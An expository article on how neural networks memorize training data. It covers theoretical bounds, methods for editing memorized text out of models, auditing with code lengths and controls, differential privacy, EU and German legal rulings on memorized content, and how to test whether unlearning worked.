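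Feldman proved that a learner's expected error is at least the lowest achievable error plus τ₁ times the number of training examples that are the only one of their type and that the learner fails to fit, where τ₁ is the average frequency of a type that appeared exactly once in training. He considers 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 types that follow Zipf's law, under which the *i*-th most common type has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their type. A learner that doesn't fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum, which is about 15% with ten classes.

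The argument also supports storing some wrong labels. If labels are usually right, the best policy is to store the label of a photograph that is the only one of its subtype, even though the label will occasionally be wrong. If the subtype has many other photographs, the learner can infer the right label from them, and storing a wrong one may do harm.

Feldman also points to private training methods, which limit how much any single example can affect the model. One such method reached 82.7% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, while ordinary training of the same network reached 92.8%. The gap fits the theory but is not a clean test of it, because private methods also add noise.

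In this argument, the network needs to store only the label, not the photograph, and a label from ten classes takes just 3.3 bits.

### Keeping details that don't matter

Some tasks require a learner to keep much more than labels, as Brown, Bun and colleagues proved in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020). Let X be *n* training examples of *d* bits each, P the distribution they come from, and M the trained model. For these tasks, any learner whose error is close enough to the lowest possible satisfies

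I(X; M | P) = Ω(*nd*),

which means that the left side grows at least in proportion to *nd*, the total number of bits in the training data. The left side, called the conditional mutual information, is the same quantity as Morris and colleagues' unintended memorization, with P as the source.

In one of the tasks, each example is a string of bits from one of many clusters, and the learner has to name the cluster. Each cluster fixes the bits at some positions and leaves the rest random. With 1,000 clusters, strings of 10,000 bits and about 400 fixed positions per cluster, two strings from the same cluster agree at about 5,200 positions, which are the 400 fixed ones and half of the others. Strings from different clusters agree at about 5,000, give or take 50. A learner that stores one full string from each cluster can therefore usually identify a new string's cluster.

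A learner that knew which positions were fixed could keep just 20 of them per cluster, which takes about 290 bits. But a learner can't tell from a single string which 400 of its 10,000 bits matter, so it has to keep a constant fraction of the string's information, and most of what it keeps is noise.

Brown and colleagues tested this on artificial data of the same kind. When a cluster had only one example, they recovered on average more than 97% of that example's bits using only the outputs of trained classifiers. For a second task, modelled on next-word prediction, they proved that a learner must retain almost all the information in some examples as its error approaches the optimum.

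These results depend on some examples being the only one from their cluster. When there are as many equally common clusters as examples, about 37% of the examples are alone in their cluster. With enough additional data, none are, and the argument no longer applies.

### How quickly more data helps

Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, calculate how much less a learner must memorize when it has several examples of the same kind. In their main problem, the examples are points scattered around an unknown centre, and the learner must distinguish new points around that centre from a general background.

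Suppose each point has 10,000 coordinates. A training point and a new point around the same centre are only weakly correlated, so a model has at most about 1/10,000 as much information about the new point as about the training point. Classifying the new point takes roughly one bit of information about it. The model must therefore hold on the order of 10,000 bits about the training point, and only about 1% of those bits concern the centre, which the learner was supposed to find.

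With *n* examples of *d* coordinates, the excess is at least on the order of *d*/*n* bits, so having ten examples instead of one reduces it from about 10,000 bits to about 1,000. Simple algorithms come close to this bound when *n* is at most about √*d*, and Feldman and colleagues conclude that more data is the only way to reduce the excess without losing accuracy. In the task with fixed positions, the excess falls much faster, roughly as *d*/2^(2*n*), because a position where two examples from the same cluster differ can't be fixed, and each new example rules out many positions this way.

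### A split that exists only on paper

The split is still well defined despite these results. A model M depends on the distribution P only through its training sample X, so the part of I(X; M) that Morris and colleagues count as generalization is exactly I(P; M), the information the model holds about the distribution. But in these tasks, an accurate model must also hold accidental details of the sample.

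Editing the model afterwards does not avoid the problem, because the theorems cover every procedure that turns the sample into a model, including those whose last step deletes memorized content. Unless that step uses further data, it must either leave the required excess in place or make the model less accurate.

It is less certain how much of this applies to language models. Brown and colleagues assume that the subpopulations are independent, which they call a significant simplification for text and images. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also calls it unclear whether the results carry over to more typical datasets. But storing rare examples may help in more ways than Feldman described. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that it can help a model with new combinations of rare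 features.

The proofs need examples in which the learner can't distinguish useful details from irrelevant ones. A model trained on 1,000 letters has plenty of evidence that the phone number in one letter doesn't help predict the number in the next. Storing the numbers wouldn't improve its accuracy on new text unless the same ones are likely to recur there. The argument for storage is stronger if only one of the letters is in Dutch, because the model can't tell which of that letter's features belong to Dutch and which to its writer.

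### Seen once, seen often

Language models of moderate size don't recite ordinary text that they have seen only once. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued training Pythia models on the models' original data, with new passages inserted at chosen intervals. After seeing a passage once, in a batch of 128 texts, a 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce only about 12 tokens of it, or 5 if the tokens were shuffled. The researchers also examined passages that the model appeared to have memorized from very few occurrences, and found that these were templates, variants of more common texts, or sequences that the model could work out.

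This doesn't contradict the theorems, which measure memorization in bits rather than recited passages and apply only to learners close to the optimum. But it means that the text researchers try to remove from networks is mostly repeated text. Removing it would not show that a model can do without examples that occur only once, which are the ones the theorems are about.

### Recall that uses general ability

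If a network stored its memorized passages in separate weights, one could delete those weights and leave the rest alone. In 2024, Huang and colleagues found evidence against separate storage. For each model, they trained a control on the same data without the inserted passages, and it still correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens in the passages that the original model recited.

For the remaining tokens, they took internal states from the model that had memorized a passage and copied them into the control. This could make the control produce the next one or two tokens of the passage, but almost never four. In most layers, more than half of the effect remained when the control processed the copied state with its own weights, which had never been trained on the passage. Huang and colleagues concluded that recall was intertwined with general language ability and would be very hard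 to remove without harming the model. The copying experiments used a model with only 160 million parameters.

Later work shows that the difficulty of removing memorized text depends on what the text is. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained a model on 20,000 simple children's stories, plus another 100 stories repeated 128 times each. In a second version, the repeated stories had random tokens attached. They then looked for the neurons responsible for the repeated material and switched them off. One of their two methods removed the random tokens with little damage to the model, but it worked less well on repeated stories without random tokens. They also prove, for a simplified linear network, that training favours storing natural text with the same features that serve general prediction.

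Random strings are therefore good for measuring how many bits a network can store, as in the capacity experiments, but they are poor evidence of where it stores ordinary text.

### Neurons reserved for memorization

Ghosal and colleagues found that forcing the separation during training failed. They let repeated texts change only a reserved set of neurons and all other texts change only the rest, the general neurons. The general neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories, so the model predicted new stories less well. Switching off the reserved neurons made its predictions worse still, because the general neurons had adapted to the reserved neurons being active.

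Their own method, memorization sinks, trains a set of shared neurons on every text. The remaining neurons, 30% of the total in the small-scale experiments, form a pool. Each text has an identifier that switches on the same selection of pool neurons whenever the text appears. Patterns common to many texts build up in the shared neurons. A text's peculiarities fade there between repetitions because training on other texts overwrites them. They last longer in the text's pool neurons, which are off for most other texts. After training, the researchers switch off the whole pool.

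Ghosal and colleagues tested this on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on one and two billion tokens. Most of the data was general text, with a small share of repeated stories. Switching off the pool closed at least half of the gap between the loss on the repeated stories and the loss on new ones. The models still predicted new stories about as well as models trained in the ordinary way.

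The removal therefore left in place up to half of the bits that an ordinary model saves on repeated stories compared with new ones. The method also depends on repetitions of a text carrying the same identifier. In small-scale tests it tolerated inconsistent identifiers in 10% of cases but worked much worse at 50%. On web data, someone would again have to decide which near-copies count as the same text.

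### What else disappears with the recitations

Most existing models have no neurons reserved for memorization. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for a division between memorization and generalization in a model that was already trained. They used the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. A small change in certain directions can destroy the model's recall of a memorized text, so the loss on that text is sharply curved in those directions. These directions differ from one memorized text to another, so they look flat when the loss is averaged over many texts, while directions that most texts depend on remain curved.

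Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature from about 20 million tokens, then deleted the flattest components from parts of three layers of OLMo-2 7B. The model correctly continued 99.9% of a set of memorized passages before the edit and 3.4% after it. On famous quotations that were not used to design the edit, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. After an earlier method, which trains on examples of what to forget, the model could still continue 60% of the quotations.

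Performance on ordinary text worsened moderately. Perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average code length in bits per token, rose from 19.0 to 22.8, so the average code length grew by about 0.26 bits per token. The effect on particular abilities varied a great deal.

| Ability | Share of original performance after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95% to 106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93% to 99% |
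| Answering factual questions from memory | 74% to 86% |
| Mathematics | 66% to 74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3% to 16% |

In one school problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original, but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorized arithmetic facts, or it may calculate with precise components that are rarely used for other text. If the second explanation is right, the flat directions contain rarely used skills as well as stored text. Removing them could then take away a model's ability to work out 2 to the power 100 as well as its ability to recite, even though a count in bits would not class the answer as memorized.

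Among factual questions, accuracy fell most on the rarest kinds of fact. It fell by 78% on questions about the heads of companies but barely changed on common facts such as a country's largest city.

Curvature may not be the only useful way to divide the weights. Merullo and colleagues also tried a simpler edit based on singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into components by size and needs no data. It left 3.0% of the passages and 17.5% of the quotations, at a slightly lower perplexity. Curvature had a clearer advantage on the quotations in a smaller, 1-billion-parameter model.

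The edit also did better on an image classifier trained on photographs of which 10% had random labels. It cut the share of these random labels that the classifier reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised accuracy on new photographs from 67.0% to 71.7%. Removing memorized content helped here because the memorized labels were wrong and the other photographs showed the right ones.

### Correcting single tokens

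Editing a model's weights affects every token it produces, including those that involve no recall. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, Zhang, Shang and Li (2026) intervene only at selected tokens. For each token in a set of training texts, they calculate how many bits the target model saves compared with a reference model. If a sentence gives Alice's phone number, both models assign high probability to "is" after "phone number", so the saving there is close to zero. The saving on the digits is large if only the target model has learned them.

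In twelve combinations of model and dataset, the 10% of tokens with the largest savings accounted for 30% to 89% of the total positive saving. Zhang and colleagues use the high-saving tokens to find a characteristic pattern in the model's internal state. As the model generates text, their method checks for this pattern at each token and shifts the state if the pattern is strong enough. On Pythia-6.9B, this reduced exact recitation of a set of training passages from 89.3% to 7.0%. Perplexity rose from 19.5 to 29.2, an increase of about 0.58 bits per token, which is more than twice the increase Merullo and colleagues reported for their model.

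Zhang and colleagues caution that a saving can come from exposure to the particular text, from a better grasp of reusable structure, or from both. They write that it "is not by itself a measure of unintended memorization" and treat high-saving tokens only as candidates for correction. In their tests, the target model saved at least a little on 47% to 94% of tokens, far more than one would expect if savings came only from stored passages. The results on Pythia-2.8B also hardly changed when the reference was a checkpoint from 2,000 training steps instead of 10,000. A model that early in training predicts English poorly, so much of the target's advantage over it must be general skill. The correction can therefore suppress recitation without accurately separating memorization from general skill.

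This method also leaves the weights untouched. Anyone who has the model can switch the correction off, and every memorized bit is still there.

### What location says about bits

Since 2024, researchers have suppressed far more recitation than Huang and colleagues' conclusion might have suggested, but editing language models after training still reduces some of their general ability. Training with memorization sinks largely avoided this loss but did not completely separate memorization from general ability.

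Memorized content can be measured in bits even if it isn't stored in a separate place. If someone compresses a grammar and a list of phone numbers into one file and encrypts it, no part of the file holds only phone numbers, and damage to any part may ruin both. Each phone number still accounts for 33 of the file's bits. Similarly, we can measure how many bits a network saves on a text even if what it memorized is entangled with what it learned.

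A successful deletion also doesn't prove that the deleted part held only memorized bits, as the loss of arithmetic shows. It doesn't prove that the bits are gone, either, because a single wrong token makes an exact recitation fail. When Merullo and colleagues shifted the starting points of their prompts, the average exact match with the memorized text doubled from 6.6 tokens to 13.3. Huang and colleagues had found a larger effect with two older removal methods, where varied prompts raised the share of fully recoverable passages from 22% to 56%.

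A better test would compare code lengths before and after the deletion. If the deletion removed only memorized bits, the code lengths of the training passages would rise to those of matched controls, which would stay the same. Ghosal and colleagues' comparison of repeated and new stories comes closest to this test.

The controls in such a test should include rare kinds of text. These count for little in an average over ordinary text, so the average could stay almost the same even if the model lost much of what it had learned from single examples. In Merullo and colleagues' experiment, performance dropped sharply on rarely mentioned facts, which is the kind of damage we would expect if Feldman's argument is right.

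## What can an audit show about data a model has kept?

Comparing code lengths with matched controls also works on a finished, unedited model. Suppose a developer trained a language model on text that included 1,000 letters to a charity, and the charity wants to know whether the model has kept them. An auditor has to make several choices, and making them after seeing the scores can easily lead to a false finding of memorization.

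### Auditing 1,000 letters

The auditor first decides what to claim and which texts to test. A random sample of letters is enough to estimate what share the model has memorized, but a claim about one client's letter requires testing that letter. The choice of which part to score also matters, because most letters open and close in standard ways. If a letter contains a phone number, the auditor can give the model everything before the number and score only the ten digits.

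Next, a program feeds the letter to the model and records the probability the model assigns to each true next token. The model doesn't have to generate anything, so a passage it would produce once in 10²¹ attempts takes no longer to score than a common phrase. The probabilities should cover the whole vocabulary. Many systems sample only from the few dozen most likely tokens and give every other token a probability of zero. If even one token in the letter is excluded this way, the entire letter has a probability of zero and an infinite code length.

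The auditor then needs a comparison, which works best with both a reference model and matched controls. The controls could be letters the charity received after the model's training ended. The conformal test of Cooper and colleagues is valid for any scoring rule fixed in advance, so the auditor can score each text by how many fewer bits the audited model needs than the reference model, instead of by code length. The standard disclaimer that wrongly passed the 17-bit threshold would no longer stand out, because a reference model would also need about 10 bits for it. Few controls would save 150 bits, so the diary entry that failed the threshold would now stand out.

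The reference model must not have trained on the letters, which would hide memorization, or on the controls. If it has trained on the controls, it encodes them in unusually few bits, and the tested model appears to save little on them. A letter the tested model never saw can then look memorized by comparison.

The auditor then subtracts the tested model's code length for each letter from the reference model's. For example, the reference model might encode one letter in 410 bits and the tested model in 352, a saving of 58 bits. The phone number accounts for 31 of these, because the tested model encodes it in 2 bits instead of 33. If the savings on 999 control letters range from −22 to 19 bits, the letter ranks first of 1,000, and its *p* is 0.1%.

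The auditor should choose an acceptable error rate that suits the claim, and set it before scoring anything. If 100 of the 1,000 letters pass at a rate of 1%, about 10 of them are probably false claims. The model has then memorized about 90, but the auditor can't tell which ones. A finding about one named client needs a stricter rate and therefore more controls. If the auditor tries several prompts on a letter and keeps the best score, they must do the same for the controls.

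In the written finding, the auditor should name the exact model version, the prompts, the reference model, the source of the controls, the rule for near-copies and the number of letters tested. The auditor should make no claim about letters that fail the test, and should report memorization separately from the risk that someone will obtain the text. The whole letter takes 352 bits, so nobody will get it by sampling. But the phone number takes only 2 bits, so someone who supplies everything before it will get it about one time in four.

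### What each level of access allows

| Access | What the auditor can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Count how often the model produces a text | 100,000 attempts reliably reveal only texts of about 15 bits or less |
| Token probabilities | Calculate code lengths for texts and controls | The result covers only the prompts tried |
| Weights | Optimize prompts, read internal states, train the model further, try other decoders | No list of decoders is complete |
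| Training records | Find copies and near-copies, choose controls that are known to be unseen, train a reference model without the text | Records show what went in, but not what stayed |

Some commercial services fall between the first two rows because they return probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens. If the true token isn't among them, the auditor learns only that its probability was no higher than the lowest one listed. The resulting code length is a lower bound, and an auditor who treats it as exact may overestimate how much the model has memorized.

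An auditor who has only the model's weights has to guess which texts it never saw in training, usually from their dates. With the training records, the auditor can check this and can also show that a letter was in the data 16 times, but testing whether the model can still encode that letter in fewer bits requires the weights. Only someone with the records and enough computing power can measure counterfactual memorization.

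### Two thousandths of a bit per token

A developer might argue that a model is far too small to have kept its training data. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold about 29 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per training token. If that capacity were divided equally among the tokens, a novel of 150,000 tokens would get about 290 bits, less than it takes to store nine ten-digit phone numbers.

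But a model need not divide its capacity equally. If it saves 2 bits per token on one novel, it uses 300,000 bits, or about 0.001% of its capacity, so memorizing the novel has no visible effect on the average. The model would have room for about 96,000 such novels if it stored nothing else.

The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 has a larger average budget, about 0.017 bits per token if it also trained on 15 trillion tokens. But more than two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* cleared the threshold that Cooper and colleagues set with a newer novel by the same author. Text that recurs across many web pages uses far more than an equal share of the budget, and most other text uses almost none. The average doesn't show this difference, so an audit should also report the largest savings and how many texts have savings that large.

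### Guessing which texts were in the training data

Averages also explain why membership inference often fails on large models. Morris and colleagues tested the simplest method, which labels every text with a loss below a chosen cutoff as training data. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of labelled texts that were training data with the share of training texts that the method found. A score of 1 is perfect, and they treat 0.5 as random guessing.

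They fitted a formula to the results on ordinary text. With *r* for the number of training sequences per parameter, it can be written as

F1 = ½ [1 + 1.34 × σ(33.14 × (0.034 − *r*))],

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The score is close to 1 when the dataset is tiny and falls to 0.5 as it grows. The printed version of the formula has the ratio upside down and two constants exchanged, which would make membership easier to infer as the dataset grows. The version above reproduces the dataset sizes that Morris and colleagues calculated for their own validation.

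For that validation, they trained two larger models on datasets chosen to give scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55.

| Sequences per parameter | Predicted score | Model with 124 million parameters | Model with 1.56 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 0.95 | 0.980 | 0.959 |
| 0.049 | 0.75 | 0.657 | 0.711 |
| 0.110 | 0.55 | 0.534 | 0.546 |

The predictions are good at the low end but miss by 4 and 9 points in the middle, where the curve is steepest. Morris and colleagues describe a typical error of only 1.5 points. The general conclusion doesn't depend on the middle of the curve. At 64 tokens per sequence, the score has already fallen to about 0.55 at 7 tokens per parameter, and the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. The formula predicts a score of 0.5 for models trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter.

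This result applies to the average sequence in a deduplicated dataset, and only to tests that use the loss alone. Such tests can't distinguish a difficult passage that the model has partly memorized from an easy one that it has never seen. An average saving of 0.002 bits per token shortens the code for a 64-token passage by only 0.12 bits. If the code lengths of unseen passages typically vary by 60 bits, an auditor would have to average about a million passages to detect the difference. The controls would also have to match the training text to within about a tenth of a bit per passage, and a gap of a year or two in subject matter could easily change the code length by more than that.

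Individual passages can differ greatly from this average. Cooper and colleagues' more recent results are also evidence about membership, because a passage that clears a calibrated threshold was probably in the training data in some form. At over 200 tokens per parameter, their model is well into the range where the formula predicts that membership inference is no better than guessing, yet most of *The Da Vinci Code* cleared the threshold. Membership inference can also succeed where extraction fails. In one of Morris and colleagues' small networks, the loss test scored 0.97 although the network completed none of its training sequences.

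### Presence and absence

A short code is good evidence that information is present. If a model saves 58 bits on a letter and no control saves nearly as many, information about that letter must have reached the model.

A long code doesn't show that information is absent, because every code length is only an upper bound and another decoder might do better. In an extreme case, someone could compress a novel to half a million bits, encrypt it with a 256-bit key and write the result into the last binary digit of half a million parameters. Changing those digits would hardly affect the model's predictions, so the audit would find no reduction in the novel's code length, but anyone with the key could recover the novel. If the encryption is secure, the theorem on pseudorandom output implies that an auditor without the key can't distinguish the altered digits from noise in any realistic amount of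 time.

Ordinary training doesn't encrypt novels, but models often keep data in milder forms that an audit can miss. Models again recalled supposedly deleted passages when researchers shifted the starting points of their prompts. A model can also recall a fact when prompted in one language but not in another. An auditor can try more prompts and more decoders, but each failure shows only that the method tried didn't find the data.

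It is easier to prove that a model hasn't kept most of its training data than that it hasn't kept a particular document. Morris and colleagues show that a model can't memorize more bits than it takes to describe the model itself. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 128 billion bits. If a good reference model needs about 3 bits per token, 15 trillion tokens of training data contain 45 trillion bits, so the 8-billion-parameter model can't have kept more than 0.3% of them, whatever decoder is used. We can't tell from the model's size which bits it kept, and one person's letter would easily fit within that limit.

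Complete training records can also support a claim that a model hasn't memorized a particular text. If neither the letter nor anything derived from it went into training, the model can't have memorized it. But the records must cover near-copies, fragments, and text that another model generated after training on the letter.

### Limiting what training can store

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, avoids the search for better decoders by limiting how much any one example can affect the model. A randomized training procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible models,

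P(A(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) is in S).

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Practical versions add a very small number δ to the right-hand side, which the following figures leave out.

Suppose one training example contains a phone number that could equally well be any of ten billion. A guess made without the model is right one time in ten billion, and using the model can multiply that success rate by at most e^ε, however much computing power the guesser has. The model can therefore improve the guess by at most 1.44 × ε of the number's 33 bits. The same factor limits how sure anyone can become that a given example was in the training data.

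| ε | Greatest gain in bits | Best chance of guessing the number | Greatest certainty about membership, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 1 in 9 billion | 52.5% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1 in 3.7 billion | 73% |
| 8 | 11.5 | 1 in 3.4 million | 99.97% |

An ε of 8 still protects the phone number fairly well but guarantees almost nothing about membership. Repetition weakens the guarantee further, because an ε of 1 for one example becomes an ε of *k* for *k* examples. If the number appears in 24 such examples, the limit exceeds 33 bits and no longer protects it. To protect people rather than documents, a developer therefore has to treat everything about one person as a single example, which is difficult with web pages.

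Developers have to apply this protection during training. At each step, the usual method limits how far any single example can move the parameters, then adds enough random noise to mask a change of that size. Adding up the privacy loss from all the steps gives ε. Noise added after ordinary training would have to mask the largest change that one example could have caused over the whole run. For a deep network, nobody has a useful limit on that change, and noise strong enough to be safe would ruin the model. Filtering the model's answers doesn't help either if people can get the weights.

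The guarantee is a property of the training procedure, so an auditor who has only the weights can't confirm it. The same weights could have come from private or ordinary training. But an audit can refute a claimed value of ε. If 10% of the letters in the training data pass a test that only 1% of unseen letters pass, then, leaving aside sampling error, ε must be at least the natural logarithm of the ratio 10, or about 2.3.

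The noise and the limits on each example also reduce accuracy, as in the earlier experiment with photographs of house numbers, and Feldman's argument implies that accuracy falls most on rare kinds of data. A differentially private model can still learn anything about a person that follows from data about other people.

### When a developer has to show absence

European regulators ask for something close to proof that a model has kept no personal data. In 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the authorities of the EU's member states, whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that such a model is not always anonymous, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and told authorities to decide case by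 case.

For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, on purpose or by accident, must both be insignificant for every person whose data went into training. Authorities have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account their cost and the available technology. If a developer makes a model anonymous and its operation involves no personal data, EU data protection law doesn't apply to that operation, even if the training was unlawful.

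Code lengths fit part of this test well. The Opinion explicitly covers probabilistic extraction, and a code length gives the probability that one attempt with a particular prompt will succeed. The expected cost of extraction can then be calculated from the cost of each attempt. But the Opinion sets no threshold for an insignificant probability, and the code length for one prompt is not an upper bound on what someone with the weights could extract. The EDPB also wants authorities to consider direct access to the model, and notes that measures applied to outputs may not protect against it. Authorities may accept different levels of testing for a public model and for one that only employees can use.

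The requirement covers each person separately, so an average can't satisfy it. The Opinion lists an analysis of the ratio between training data and parameters among the documents that developers should ideally provide. The model with 8 billion parameters would look very safe by that measure, but its average budget doesn't show how much it has kept about the person whose details recur on 50 web pages.

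The Opinion also recognizes that it is harder to show that a model has kept no data than to show that it has kept some. If a model withstands well-known attacks, this is evidence only that it resists those attacks. The Opinion describes the use of techniques such as differential privacy as crucial in assessing how a developer trained a model, although no single item on its list is conclusive. If an authority can't confirm that the developer took effective measures, it may find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

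Data protection law covers more than a count of bits can measure. A yes-or-no diagnosis may take only one bit to encode but do more harm than a long memorized disclaimer. Whether a string of digits identifies anyone depends on what other information is available. The law also covers inaccurate personal data that a model infers statistically, according to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). If a chatbot gives a wrong number for a named woman, its answer can still concern her, even if the model doesn't shorten the encoding of her real number.

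### When a claimant has to show presence

A copyright claimant has the easier task of showing that a work is in the model. In November 2025, Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) decided a case that GEMA, a German music rights society, had brought against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on them. According to the court's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot simple questions such as "What are the lyrics of [title]?" with web search switched off, and it gave recognizable but altered versions of the lyrics.

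Part of the court's reasoning resembles a count of bits, though the court didn't calculate any code lengths. OpenAI argued that a user can provoke almost any output, and gave the example of a thirteen-part riddle. One part asked for six times six, and another for what lies between sunrise and sunset. Together, the answers made two lines from each of two songs. The court replied that GEMA's prompts were nothing like this. Unlike the riddle, which spells out the words, a song title contains far too few bits to specify them, so the model has to supply the rest.

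The court then ruled out chance because the lyrics were long and complex. A better test is whether a model could have predicted the lyrics without training on them, but for whole lyrics the difference hardly matters. At 2 bits per token, a 300-token lyric would take 600 bits to encode with a model that had never trained on it. For a short refrain made of stock phrases, the court's method would need matched controls. The court accepts perplexity and entropy as ways to detect memorization when the training data is unknown, and notes that OpenAI's API can return the probabilities such a test requires. Mondaq's *Munich Court Finds Copyright Infringement Of Song Lyrics Memorised By ChatGPT* mentions token probabilities "often close to 100%" for memorized content. If every token had a probability of 99%, the 300-token lyric would take about 4 bits.

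The court held that memorized lyrics in a model are a reproduction. It compared the model to an MP3 file, which is a copy of a song even though compression discards part of the sound. The court found it sufficient that the model can generate likely token sequences that recognizably reproduce the lyrics. In rate-distortion terms, the legal distortion measure is whether people recognize the work, so an exact-match code length can understate what matters legally. The court also held that nobody has to locate a separate block of data for each song. This agrees with the evidence that bits can be measured even when a network mixes what it has memorized with what it has learned.

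German law also has an exception for copying in preparation for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find information such as patterns, trends and correlations. LG München I found that the exception can cover the preparation of training data but not memorized lyrics in the finished model. The difference between learning patterns and keeping works therefore matters in law, and measuring unintended memorization is directly relevant to it. The published judgment lists an appeal to the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

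The same court went further on 31 July 2026, when it ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, a company that generates music. According to LG München I (2026), GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the original lyrics, the title and a style for six songs, but nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm. Since the prompts contained the lyrics, only the music could be evidence of memorization. They entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and 4 times for "Mambo No. 5", and GEMA said it had submitted the most striking result for each song.

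An audit would have to allow for this selection. Choosing the best of 176 attempts can make a coincidence at most 176 times as likely, which is equivalent to about 7.5 bits. At 2 bits per note, a melody of 40 notes takes 80 bits, so selection could explain a match of a few notes but not a close match of all 40. A fair control would make 176 attempts with the lyrics of a song released after training and submit the best of those as well.

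Suno argued that a higher probability of some output is not a stored copy. The court answered that probability bears only on the factual question of whether the model has memorized the work, and that a copy can exist even if perceiving it requires full access to the parameters. On that reasoning, a passage with a code length of 70 bits could be a copy even though no user will ever obtain it. The court has not had to decide such a case, because GEMA obtained recognizable outputs in both of its lawsuits.

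### A model that stores no works

The High Court in London reached a different result a week before the OpenAI judgment. Smith (2025), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, considered whether Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The law firm Wiggin (2025) quotes her finding that "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" and that its weights are purely the product of learned patterns and features.

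That finding is weak evidence about neural networks in general. According to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the parties had agreed that the weights store no visual information from the training images. If so, the judge didn't have to weigh measurements of what the weights contain. A much larger saving on particular photographs than on matched controls would have challenged that premise, but would not have settled what English law means by an infringing copy. Getty went to the Court of Appeal the following year, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports.

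Other claims don't depend on what a model has kept. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright. A response can reproduce a news article that the chatbot has just found on the web, even if the model's weights hold no information about it. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a US appeals court upheld a ruling against Ross Intelligence for training a legal research service on material from Westlaw. When the alleged infringement is copying for training, the training records are the best evidence, and it is no defence that the model no longer holds any of the text.

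## Can these measures verify that data has been unlearned?

Suppose one of the charity's clients asks the developer to remove her letter from the model. Deleting the letter from the training data doesn't change the trained model's weights. The developer could train a new model on everything else, but doing that for every request would be too expensive with a large model. Researchers have therefore devised many methods of unlearning, which change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the chosen data. A long code for the letter doesn't prove that such a method worked, for the same reason that it can't prove absence in any other audit. But an auditor checking for unlearning at least knows how the model should behave if the method worked.

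### The retrained model as the standard

Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce different models with different probabilities. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines unlearning as exact if it produces each possible model with the same probability as retraining from scratch on the remaining data. Approximate unlearning only has to come close to the result of retraining, either in the model's parameters or in its behaviour.

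An unlearned model should therefore give a deleted text the same code length as a model retrained without that text would. This is usually much shorter than the longest code length the developer could achieve. The client's letter contains a greeting, ordinary grammar and perhaps a sentence about opening hours that appears in many other letters. A retrained model would predict all of these well, so an unlearned one should too.

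The same logic applies to classifiers. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) reports an experiment in forgetting examples that the original model had memorized only slightly. The original model classified all of them correctly, and models retrained without them still classified 73.6% correctly on average. One unlearning method reduced accuracy on these examples to 36.2%, far below the 73.6% target.

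### From 60 bits to 390 and back

Suppose the original model encodes a passage in 60 bits and a model retrained without that passage encodes it in 380. The 320-bit difference estimates the passage's counterfactual memorization from a single pair of models, and unlearning should reduce it to about zero. If the passage takes 390 bits after unlearning, the unlearning looks complete, because retraining with different random choices might easily give 370 or 390.

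A tester then briefly trains the unlearned model and the retrained one on the same new data, which contains neither the passage nor anything derived from it.

| Bits needed for the passage | Unlearned model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the further training | 390 | 380 |
| After the further training | 120 | 375 |

The new data can't explain the unlearned model's drop of 270 bits, because the retrained model trained on the same data and improved by only 5. The remaining difference of 255 bits must come from information that was already in the unlearned model's weights. Unlearning made the passage improbable but left most of the information in the weights.

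If both models had stayed near 380, the result would have been weaker evidence, because some other update might still bring the passage back. The tester would also have to check that the two models learned the new data equally well, since an unlearned model might stay at 390 bits just because it has become hard to train. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) reports that low recovery of removed content sometimes coincided with a much poorer ability to learn new tasks.

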